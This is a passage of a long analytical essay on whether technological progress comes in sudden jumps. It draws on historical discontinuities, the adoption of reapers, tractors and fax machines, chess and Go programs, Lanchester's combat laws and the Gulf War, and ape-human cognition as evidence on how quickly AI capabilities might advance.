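In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the temperature record for superconductors (materials that conduct electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after the new ceramic. Grace suggests that people who see a jump should expect further rapid progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

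The method probably produces some of this pattern. Suppose a record that has been rising by one unit a year starts to rise by ten, and the next measurement comes two years later. The record is now 20 units higher, which counts as a discontinuity of 18 years under this method. The growth rate changed without any jump in the record, but the data were too sparse to show this.

Measuring discontinuities in years makes them much harder for a fast-moving technology to produce, as a reader of Grace's post pointed out. The 1919 flight counted as a jump of 351 years because it made the crossing four times as fast. If a technology's performance doubles every two years, a ten-year jump requires a 32-fold improvement beyond the trend, and a hundred-year jump requires about a quadrillion-fold improvement. The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and image labelling, had no ten-year discontinuity. This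 is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it sounds, both for this reason and because the image series covered only three years.

### What kind of measure jumps

The AI Impacts survey found far more jumps in single features of a product than in how well the product did its job.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends studied | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
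| Feature of a product | Size of the largest ships | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Overall performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Other | Price of books | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

Only three of the 38 trends were attempts to measure value after costs, and none had a discontinuity. This fits AI Impacts' argument that payoffs should grow more smoothly than capabilities, but three is a very small sample, and the data were especially poor.

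Several of the largest jumps in technology brought little benefit to the people behind them. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay cables. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, and the Germans used it mainly to frighten people. On the other hand, penicillin, one of the most valuable drugs ever discovered, caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. It was much less unpleasant to take than the earlier drugs, but may not have cured the disease any better.

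### Sempere's estimate

A survey that starts from suspected jumps cannot show how common jumps are. In *Added techprior database* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere instead went through 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the 19 "big" and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be about 4 of the 50, or 8 per cent.

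Sempere's list is less biased than AI Impacts', but his judgements are rougher, because he mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and decided for himself. For example, he marks aviation as a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them". AI Impacts finds no jump in airspeed then, and puts the discontinuity in 1919, when aeroplanes could first cross the ocean. The two percentages therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

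An AI Impacts researcher replied that a third might be too low. The survey had covered eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which he had marked as plausibly big. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust, or about 43 per cent of the seven. Applying that rate to all 12 technologies he had marked as plausibly big would give about 5 in 50 instead of 4. The researcher also noted that some of the 50 were broad fields, such as robotics, in which a jump somewhere is likely even if jumps are rare. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to choose between such estimates. He also compared broad fields with narrow ones and found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of each.

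Another critic thought the exercise nearly useless for judging risk, because almost anything looks continuous if you collect enough data afterwards. He suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people it affected, and gave the example of how European progress in shipbuilding looked to the Aztecs. European ships had improved over centuries, but the Aztecs saw none of that before Spanish ships reached the coast of Mexico. This is a fair objection to using either percentage to forecast upheaval.

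Sempere put the chance of a large, robust discontinuity in AI at about 30 per cent, well above his 8 per cent estimate for technology in general, but he said he had not reached the AI figure in a principled way.

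## How reapers, tractors and fax machines came into use

Ships carried most passengers across the Atlantic for almost forty years after Alcock and Brown flew across it. A new machine changes an economy only when many people use it, and adoption can have its own thresholds. A machine may get slightly cheaper or better every year until it costs less than the old method for many buyers at about the same time. Buyers may also wait for each other, because a machine like the telephone is useless if nobody else has one.

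### The reaper

A reaper is a horse-drawn machine for cutting ripe grain. Before it, American farmers cut grain by hand. Ripe wheat spoils if it stands too long, so a farmer could plant only as much as the available workers could cut in a couple of weeks. Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834, but farmers bought few for twenty years. Karl Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, reports that McCormick's family sold two machines in 1841, seven in 1842 and 29 in 1843. In 1859 McCormick and his brothers sold more than 5,000.

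The traditional explanation is the Crimean War, which cut Russian grain exports in the mid-1850s and raised the price of wheat. In 1966 the economic historian Paul David proposed another in *The Mechanization of Reaping in the Ante-Bellum Midwest*. A reaper costs its owner about the same each year however much grain it cuts, while the wages it saves grow with every acre. It therefore pays only on farms above a certain size:

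threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper ÷ wages saved per acre

Suppose a reaper costs $18 a year and saves 40 cents in wages on each acre. The threshold is then 45 acres of grain. If wages rise by a third, the saving is 53 cents an acre and the threshold falls to 34 acres, even though the machine is no better or cheaper.

David's estimates for the Midwest were close to these round numbers. He put the threshold at about 46 acres of grain in 1849–53 and about 35 acres in 1854–57. Railway builders were hiring many of the region's workers, so wages rose relative to the price of a reaper. Meanwhile the average farm grew from about 25 acres of grain to about 30, so the gap between the average farm and the threshold shrank from about 21 acres to five.

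The average farm was still too small for a reaper, so explaining the surge in sales requires knowing how widely farm sizes varied. Suppose they follow a bell curve around an average of 30 acres, with about two thirds of farms between 20 and 40. The table shows what happens as the threshold falls by ten acres at a time.

| Threshold (acres of grain) | Share of farms large enough |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% |
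| 50 | 2% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

The first ten-acre fall in the threshold puts about 2 per cent of farms above it, and the fall from 40 to 30 acres adds another 34 per cent. Many farms cross the threshold together because they are about the same size.

In *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, Pomfret (1974) added the distribution of farm sizes to David's model and applied it to Ontario, where farmers took up the reaper about a decade later than in the United States. His estimates followed the actual pace of adoption. He also found a "critical region" in which changes in wages or farm size that had previously made little difference began to affect many farms.

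David emphasised wages and prices in explaining why the threshold moved, but Pomfret found that better machines mattered most in Ontario, followed by larger grain fields. An early reaper needed two workers, one of whom raked the cut grain off the machine. Later models raked automatically and needed only one.

In 1975 the economist Alan Olmstead challenged a more basic assumption of David's, that each farmer bought a reaper for his own fields. Neighbours often used one machine on several farms. Pomfret puts a reaper's capacity at about 110 acres a season, so three farms with 30 acres of grain each could have shared one and passed David's threshold easily, even in 1850.

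If sharing was easy, something else must have delayed adoption. Olmstead's explanation was that the reapers of the 1830s were crude, heavy and unreliable, and that David was wrong to assume reapers had hardly improved by the 1870s. McCormick later admitted that the first two he sold, in 1840, were not very useful. According to Rhodes, historians came to believe otherwise partly because McCormick's company spent decades advertising the claim that he had invented a finished machine in 1831.

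Pomfret studied renting and sharing in Ontario and found no evidence that overturned the farm-size model. Sharing was limited because neighbours' wheat tends to ripen in the same fortnight, and the last farmer in the queue may lose part of his crop. It probably lowered the threshold but did not eliminate it. David and Olmstead both describe gradual change followed by a rush of buyers, but the change is mostly in wages for David and in the machine for Olmstead.

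Hussey patented his reaper before McCormick and sold more machines in the 1830s, but he did not make most of the money from reapers. McCormick moved to Chicago in 1847, close to the farms that would soon need reapers, and built a large sales network there. By 1889 his company could make more than 100,000 machines a year.

### Tractors and horses

Reapers still needed horses. Tractors replaced the horses, but this took about forty years. The figures below are rounded from American farm statistics.

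| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Tractors on farms (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24 | 0.001 |
| 1920 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 1930 | 19 | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 1960 | 3 | 4.7 |

The number of animals fell by between five and seven million in every decade, so there was no sudden collapse. The percentage decline rose from about a quarter in the 1920s to about 60 per cent in the 1950s because fewer animals were left. Cars and lorries also replaced some of the horses.

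Early tractors could do only part of a horse's work. Most had wheels a fixed distance apart and would crush growing corn if driven through the rows. Tractors that could work among row crops became common only in the 1930s. Olmstead and Paul Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, write that farmers long kept both horses and tractors, mainly because of these limitations. They also find that larger farms bought more tractors and that tractors led to larger farms.

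Economists long thought that farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. Adjusted for inflation, a tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers were buying them much faster. One study of the corn belt concluded that for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that it made sense for farmers to be slow to switch to tractors. The price of a tractor stayed about the same, but its quality, by their index, more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Wages mattered too. Horses take more labour to work and look after, so a farmer lost little by keeping them while labour was cheap. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half in the next four years and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

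Their model also estimates how sharply farmers switched, with an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5 between tractor work and horse work. This means that when the cost of tractor work falls by 1 per cent relative to horse work, the ratio of tractor work to horse work rises by about 5.5 per cent. A 10 per cent fall in relative cost raises the ratio by almost 80 per cent, and halving the cost raises it about 44 times. With an elasticity of 1, halving the cost would only double the ratio. If tractors and horses had been perfect substitutes, every farmer would have switched as soon as the costs were equal.

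Manuelli and Seshadri's model predicts about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s when they hold wages at their 1910 level, and the shortfall is severe when they hold tractor quality at its 1910 level instead. These results depend on a model they adjusted to match the numbers of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between test it. The model tracks the number of tractors well over those years, but after 1940 its number of horses falls much faster than the actual number did.

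The model also assumes that any farmer can rent a tractor for as long as he needs it, so the size of his farm doesn't matter. David's model of the reaper assumes almost the opposite. Both models produce slow adoption, then rapid adoption, then a levelling off, so that pattern alone isn't enough to tell which kind of threshold was involved.

The switch to tractors freed a great deal of land and labour. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) estimates that a mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed. At that rate, 23 million fewer animals would have freed almost 70 million acres for other crops. Over the same fifty years, the number of farm workers fell from 11.7 million to 6 million.

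Forty years is slow, but most technologies take decades to spread. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a survey of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 per cent to 90 per cent of their eventual use. A new technology can match the cost of the old one at a definite date, but adoption is usually much more gradual.

### Waiting for other users

A farmer could plough with a tractor whether or not anyone else owned one, but a telephone is worth more to each user the more other people have one. The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs analysed products of this kind in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (1974).

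A simple version of his argument needs only one equation. Let n be the share of people who have joined a telephone network. Suppose joining is worth v × n to each person, where v ranges evenly from 0 for people who hate the telephone to 1 for those who love it. The keenest people join first. When a share n has joined, the least keen member has a v of 1 − n, and the most that person will pay is:

p = n(1 − n)

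This is low when n is small, because there is hardly anyone to call, and when n is close to 1, because only people who dislike telephones are left to join. It peaks at 0.25, when half the population has joined.

At a price of 0.16, the equation has two solutions, n = 0.2 and n = 0.8. The lower one, 20 per cent membership, is the network's critical mass. Suppose 19 per cent of people have joined, and everyone then reconsiders. The service is worth 0.16 or more only to people whose v is at least 0.16/0.19, or 0.84, so membership falls to 16 per cent. At that size the service isn't worth the price to anyone, and the network disappears. If 21 per cent have joined, membership rises to 24 per cent by the same calculation, then to 33, 51, 69, 77 and 79, and settles at 80.

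A lower price reduces the critical mass. At a price of 0.09, the critical mass is 10 per cent, and a network that passes it grows to 90 per cent. A network with 15 per cent of the population will shrink to nothing at a price of 0.13 but grow to 86 per cent at 0.12. A small price cut therefore has a large effect if it brings the critical mass below the network's current size, and very little effect otherwise. This is also why a company may give its service away at first and charge for it once the network is large enough to grow without help.

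Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, use "critical mass" differently, to mean the smallest network that can last at some price. In the example this is 50 per cent of the population, the size at which people will pay the most. They assume that buyers somehow coordinate on the largest network the price allows, so as the price falls slowly past 0.25, the network jumps from nothing to half the population.

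They also show that a monopoly has the same critical mass as a competitive industry. Its network starts at the same cost but then stays smaller than it would under competition. A monopoly has a reason to build a larger network, because it gains from every extra member, but it also gains by keeping its price high, and in their model this second motive is stronger.

### The American fax market

Fax machines send copies of documents over telephone lines, and a person with the only fax machine in the world has no use for it. In the late 1970s manufacturers accepted a common standard. Economides and Himmelberg report that fax machines still cost more than $2,000 on average in the early 1980s, and that Americans owned fewer than a million in 1983. The average price then fell to about $500 in 1985 and $250 in 1987, mainly because electronic components got cheaper.

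Fax machine sales grew by about 20 per cent a year in the first half of the 1980s. They more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988. Economides and Himmelberg put the number of machines at more than 10 million by 1991, although the data for their statistical model show only about 7.6 million in 1992.

Most of the fall in price came before the surge in sales, so price probably doesn't fully explain the surge. Economides and Himmelberg think buyers were responding largely to the growing number of other people who had fax machines, and to the expectation that more people would get them.

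Part of the delay is simply that people put off buying something when its price is falling fast, which their model also includes. Suppose the interest rate is 20 per cent a year and a $1,000 machine will cost $500 next year. Buying now instead of waiting costs $200 in interest plus the $500 fall in price, so the machine has to be worth at least $700 in its first year. Once the price is $250 and falling by only $20 a year, the machine has to be worth just $70. A surge in sales is therefore likely when prices stop falling quickly, even for a product with no network effect.

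Economides and Himmelberg try to separate the two causes by estimating how much of the growth prices and incomes can explain, and attributing the rest to the network. They find a strong network effect, but its size is hard to believe. Their main estimates imply that doubling the number of fax machines makes each one between 12 and 70 times as valuable to its owner. They find these numbers troubling themselves, and another version of the model lowers the figure to about six. The direction of the effect is believable, since a fax machine is useless without others to connect to, but 14 or 15 years of data are too little to estimate how large it was.

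### Lock-in

Dependence on other users can also decide which of two rival products survives. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist Brian Arthur, models customers who arrive in random order and choose between products A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also likes a product better the more people have already bought it.

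Suppose a customer's own preference between products A and B counts for as much as a lead of ten sales. While sales are close, customers buy the one they prefer. But if A gets 11 sales ahead, even people who prefer B will buy A, and B never sells again. On average, one product gets that far ahead after only 121 customers. Chance decides which one wins, and the market then stays with it even if the other would have become better with more development, an outcome Arthur called lock-in.

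The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. David told its story in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The designers of an early typewriter arranged the letters partly to stop the metal arms from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. By the time better machines had solved the jamming problem, the layout was too well established to change.

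In 1936 August Dvorak patented a keyboard layout that he said was much faster. David cited U.S. Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining a typist on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. If so, offices had been using an inferior keyboard for decades because of an accident of timing.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments had serious flaws and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in them. They preferred a 1956 government study, in which typists needed about 100 hours of practice on Dvorak's layout just to regain their old speed. QWERTY had also beaten several rival keyboards in the early years, when typing contests were popular and manufacturers competed hard. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY was about as good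 as the alternatives, and that if a much better keyboard had existed, someone would have made money by getting offices to switch.

David later replied that small early events can decide which product wins even if the winner is not a bad one. That seems right, but QWERTY is then poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad products. The 100 hours of practice give a rough idea of how much lock-in protects an established product. If a new layout is 5 per cent faster, a typist needs about 2,000 hours of typing to make up the practice time, which is a year of full-time work or more than five years at an hour a day. If it is 40 per cent faster, 250 hours are enough.

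## Chess engines, the 1991 Gulf War and contests of relative strength

In a contest, the payoff depends on the competitors' relative strength, so a small lead can bring a large payoff. A keyboard that is 5 per cent faster may never be worth the trouble of learning, but a sprinter who is 1 per cent faster than her rival finishes a 100-metre race about a metre ahead, and if both run consistently she wins nearly every time. The more luck affects the result, the larger the lead a competitor needs to win regularly.

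### Elo ratings

Chess players measure their strength with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's average score per game should be:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating compared with the opponent's | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 800 lower | 1% |
| 400 lower | 9% |
| 200 lower | 24% |
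| Equal | 50% |
| 200 higher | 76% |
| 400 higher | 91% |
| 800 higher | 99% |

Suppose a program starts 382 points below a grandmaster, which gives it an expected score of 10 per cent, and gains 50 points a year. It will take just over 15 years to get 382 points above him, where its expected score is 90 per cent. A year's progress raises its score from 50 to 57 per cent when the two are equally strong, but only from 1 to 1.3 per cent when the program is 800 points behind, a gain too small for the grandmaster to notice.

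The shift takes fifteen years in single games, but it is faster in a match. Suppose the program and its opponent play 21 games every year, with no draws, and whoever wins more of them takes the whole prize. The program's chance of winning the prize rises from 9 per cent when it is 100 points behind to 91 per cent when it is 100 points ahead, a gain that takes four years.

### Programs against grandmasters

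In 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat the program Deep Thought 2–0. In February 1996 its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, won its first game against him but lost the match 4–2. IBM upgraded the machine heavily, and in May 1997 it won the rematch 3½–2½.

A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence of superiority, though people often treat that match as the moment when computers overtook humans at chess. Taken at face value, the margin implies a lead of about 58 rating points, or little more than a year's progress in the example. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew a match with another program in 2002, and Kasparov drew two more matches with computers in 2003. In 2005 the program Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ to ½.

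Adams's heavy defeat came 16 years after Kasparov's easy win, close to the 15 years in the example. The comparison is rough because the matches were short and involved different players and programs.

The programs themselves improved steadily. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates them by having them play thousands of games against each other on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the top rating rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress. (Elsewhere, AI Impacts gives a little over five years and dates the jump to 2007.) Part of the jump came from the association's move to faster computers, which coincided with the arrival of a strong new program, Rybka 3.

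Computers became exponentially faster over the same period, while the engines' ratings rose in a straight line, so their results against any one human followed an S-shaped curve.

People could still contribute to good chess after programs began to beat them. In 1998 Kasparov started promoting games in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it was better than a strong computer alone.

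A human partner helps a chess program only by correctly overruling it, which happened less often as the programs improved. Accounts of the period usually date the end of the human contribution to sometime in the 2010s, though good data are scarce. If those accounts are right, human help remained useful for more than a decade after Deep Blue's victory.

### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky has argued that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds. If so, a machine that improves steadily might spend many years below the human range and then cross it quickly.

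Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* puts a novice at 800 on the Elo scale, an intermediate player at 1,700, an expert at 2,300 and the highest-rated human ever at 2,882. By Elo's formula, the intermediate player would score about 3 per cent against the expert, and the expert would score about the same against the record holder.

At 50 points a year, a program would take about 42 years to go from novice to record holder. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that real programs took about 49 years. The change looked much faster to an individual player, who might have gone in 15 years from winning nearly every game against computers to losing nearly every game.

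The ratings are weaker evidence than the 49 years. Contests magnify small differences, so a wide gap in ratings does not prove a wide gap in anything else. Two sprinters who differ by 1 per cent in speed would be far apart on an Elo scale if the faster one nearly always won. The human record also changes over time, and AI Impacts thinks it would probably be lower if top players had not learned from chess programs.

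In the board game Go, programs moved through the top of the human range much faster. In 2014 the best programs still needed a head start of four stones to beat a strong professional. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 without a head start. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. A later version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals around the end of 2016.

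DeepMind later rated the version that beat Fan at 3,144 and the one that beat Lee at 3,739. A gain of 595 points would take about 12 years at 50 points a year. Ratings from games between versions of one program may exaggerate the improvement against humans, but the gain was still far faster than any in chess.

AlphaGo's main advantage was its use of a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to pick promising moves and judge positions. Faster computers made such networks practical, but the method also mattered a great deal. A more recent neural network program can play at a strong amateur level on one ordinary processor core with almost no searching ahead, which older programs could not do even on large clusters of computers.

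Go programs had existed since the late 1960s, however, and spent decades at amateur level. They moved quickly only through the top part of the human range. Chess and Go suggest that how long a machine takes to cross that range depends heavily on the task and on whether someone finds a better method partway.

### Lanchester's square law

Small advantages can grow during a battle, because every soldier who falls stops shooting. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the consequences during the First World War. Suppose two armies have A and B soldiers, and everyone can aim at any enemy. Each soldier in the first army disables a enemies a minute, and each soldier in the second disables b. The armies then shrink at these rates:

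dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. An army's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per soldier multiplied by the square of its numbers.

If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 of equal quality until one side has nobody left, the larger army ends with √(1,000² − 800²) survivors, which is 600. It loses 400 soldiers to destroy 800. It starts with only 1.25 times as many soldiers as its enemy, but when it is down to 700 the enemy has 361, a ratio of nearly two to one.

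The result is different if soldiers can only fight one against one, as in a narrow pass. Under Lanchester's linear law, each side then loses the same number, so an army of 1,000 that wipes out an army of 800 has 200 soldiers left.

| Size of the smaller army, against 1,000 | Survivors under the square law | Survivors under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 141 | 10 |
| 950 | 312 | 50 |
| 900 | 436 | 100 |
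| 800 | 600 | 200 |
| 500 | 866 | 500 |

The square law is steepest near parity, where an army of 1,000 facing 990 wins with about 141 survivors. Quality has a similar effect. If two armies of 1,000 meet, one that is 20 per cent more effective per soldier wins with about 408 survivors. However, the law squares numbers but not quality, so an army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to draw.

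The law also explains why commanders try to divide their enemies. Two armies of 1,000 that meet all at once should destroy each other. If one army can instead fight the other one half at a time, it should have 866 soldiers left after the first fight and 707 after the second.

Real battles follow these equations poorly. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel found that the square law closely matched American losses on the Japanese island of Iwo Jima, but he had daily figures for only one side. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on historical data, eight of them by outside researchers. None established the square law or really established the linear law. One of the nine, *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004), used detailed daily records from two of the largest battles of the Second World War.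 *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) added data on air attacks and covered the whole campaign, but still found that neither law fit.

Some researchers have improved the fit by adding a factor for tactical advantage and letting it change partway through the battle, but almost any equation fits better with more numbers to adjust. Others found that an army's losses sometimes depend mainly on its own size, perhaps because a bigger army offers more targets.

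Lanchester's assumptions are probably the problem. Soldiers hide, run out of ammunition and can't all see the enemy, and most armies retreat long before they lose everyone. The square law shows how a modest advantage could produce a lopsided result, but it doesn't reliably predict when that will happen.

### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States began six weeks of air attacks on the Iraqi army, followed by a four-day ground offensive. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) reports that 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died in the attack, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel had lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate in its 1967 war, which many people regarded as a model of easy victory.

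Every published forecast of the coalition's losses was too high. The closest was three times the actual number, the next closest was six times, and most were more than ten times. Some official forecasts were reportedly over 200 times the actual number.

At the battle of 73 Easting on 26 February, an American cavalry force with 68 armoured vehicles ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, during a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. For the square law to produce that result, each American vehicle would have to be about 95 times as effective as each Iraqi one.

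Biddle doubts that any single cause can explain such results. Air attacks had destroyed about half of Iraq's tanks in the area but less than a quarter of the Republican Guard's, and at least 600 surviving tanks fought back. Better American tanks can't be the whole explanation, because the US Marines mostly used a 1960s model and lost fewer tanks than the army did. Numbers can't be either, since the Americans won several of the main battles against forces of equal or greater size. The Iraqis were much less skilled, but so were the losers of several earlier wars in which the winners suffered far more.

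His own explanation is that advanced technology made mistakes much more damaging. The Iraqis piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a modern tank shell, and the Americans could tell from them exactly where to aim. With thermal sights, which detect heat, the Americans could find those targets through the sandstorm from much farther away than the Iraqis could see.

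The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming. After weeks of bombing, tank crews had learned to stay away from their vehicles and run for shelter when they heard explosions, so many were out of their tanks when the American ground attack began.

### Refighting 73 Easting

Biddle tested this explanation with a computer simulation of the battle. The version closest to the real events averaged two American vehicles lost, compared with one in the actual battle. He then removed American advantages and corrected the two Iraqi mistakes in different combinations.

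| American force | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
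| Spread out in small groups | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

Correcting either mistake alone hardly helps the Iraqis, because the other is enough to destroy them, but correcting both raises American losses from two vehicles to almost 50. An Iraqi commander who corrected the mistakes one at a time would have seen almost no benefit until he corrected the second.

The results also show that the effects of separate causes can't simply be added up. Without thermal sights, the Americans lose 14 more vehicles if the Iraqis make both mistakes, but about 37 more if they make only one. Biddle concludes that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between armies of equal skill. The Americans needed skill too, since a badly organised advance with the same equipment lost more than ten times as many vehicles (last row).

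The figure of "almost 50" assumes that the Iraqis shoot and maintain their tanks as well as Americans, because the simulation gives both sides American-quality crews by default. Biddle says in a footnote that the real Iraqi army would have needed sweeping reforms to fight that well, not just better-dug positions and working radios.

The result also depends on the kind of hole. He assumed that Iraqi tanks could hide completely until they saw a target, then drive up a ramp to fire. When the US Army ran the simulation with simpler positions that left the turret exposed, the results were much closer to those with one mistake uncorrected. The jump in losses may therefore be real, but where it occurs is uncertain.

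### Biddle's critics

Three articles challenged Biddle's explanation in 1997. Biddle (1997) replies to them in detail in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* and gives his own account of their arguments.

Daryl Press argued that superior skill and superior technology were each enough to win easily, so neither was necessary. He pointed to Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and to Wadi al Batin, where armour protected modern American tanks even at short range. Biddle replies that defending is normally much safer than attacking, so Burqan is weak evidence about a war in which the coalition mostly attacked. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between four and eleven hits but knocked out four modern American tanks. Biddle takes this as evidence that the American tanks were vulnerable and the Iraqis were bad shots.

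Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press was explaining why the coalition won easily, while Biddle was explaining why it lost so many fewer soldiers than earlier armies that had also won easily. Either advantage alone might have been enough for an easy win, even if the record low losses required both.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle relied too heavily on one short battle and paid too little attention to air power. They thought the coalition's better knowledge of the battlefield explained more. Biddle replied that the simulation was only one of several kinds of evidence. He also pointed out that the Iraqi army had fought badly against Iran in the 1980s, when it faced no serious threat from the air, so the bombing can't have caused all its incompetence. Thomas Keaney also defended the importance of air power, but Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air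 Power in the Persian Gulf War*, later sided with Biddle on this point, calling air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory.

Biddle's best evidence from outside the war comes from the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert. In hundreds of mock battles there, American units with modern tanks have nearly always lost to a highly skilled American force playing the enemy with simulated Soviet-type tanks. That supports his claim that good equipment is not enough, although the home force also knows the ground better.

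The coalition had large advantages in training, equipment and control of the air, so its victory is a poor example of a slight edge deciding a war. It is better evidence that advantages can achieve far more together than their separate effects would suggest. The political payoff was smaller than the military one. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi leader, stayed in power until an American-led invasion in 2003.

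## How human ancestors pulled away from other apes

Humans are now far more numerous and powerful than other apes. About eight billion people are alive today, compared with perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, whose survival depends mainly on what people do to their forests. Yet the two species share an ancestor that lived only about six or seven million years ago, and their brains have much the same parts.

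### Bigger brains on the same plan

A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres and a human's is about 1,350. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size.

The brains of human ancestors grew slowly. The australopiths, upright-walking apes that lived in Africa between about four and two million years ago, had brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Brain size has tripled since then, according to *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025). *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) shows a trend line through 233 fossil skulls in which brain volume grows by about 50 per cent every million years, or 1 per cent in 24,000 years, which is roughly a thousand generations.

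Skulls show that the brains of human ancestors grew unevenly. Brain size barely changed between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, and brains have shrunk a little since the last ice age. But most of the growth happened within species, rather than through large-brained species replacing small-brained ones.

If Anyone Builds It infers from this history that intelligence has at least one threshold. Human ancestors' brains grew gradually and never developed a special part for engineering, but humans became able to do things no other animal can. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if this happened to humans, it can probably happen to AI. They suggest that the threshold might have been language, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough before any of them became useful. A machine might need to be only three or four times larger to cross it, and AI systems have grown by much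 more than that. OpenAI's GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as GPT-2.

But brain size can't be the whole explanation. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. Some late Neanderthals had brains of 1,600 to 1,700 cubic centimetres, larger than most people's today, but the Neanderthals died out.

The timing doesn't fit either. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for about 96 per cent of that time they all lived by hunting and gathering. The human population grew from scattered bands to eight billion people while brains stayed the same size or shrank. If larger brains took humans past a threshold, the resulting power over the world came very late.

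### Testing apes and toddlers

AI Impacts doubts that humans succeeded mainly because each individual was much cleverer than an ape. Humans may instead have succeeded because groups became better at sharing what their members knew. AI Impacts would find the argument from human evolution stronger if individual people proved radically superior to apes on particular mental tests.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and cause and effect. On social tasks, such as following a pointing finger or copying a demonstrated solution, the children scored about 74 per cent and the apes about 35 per cent.

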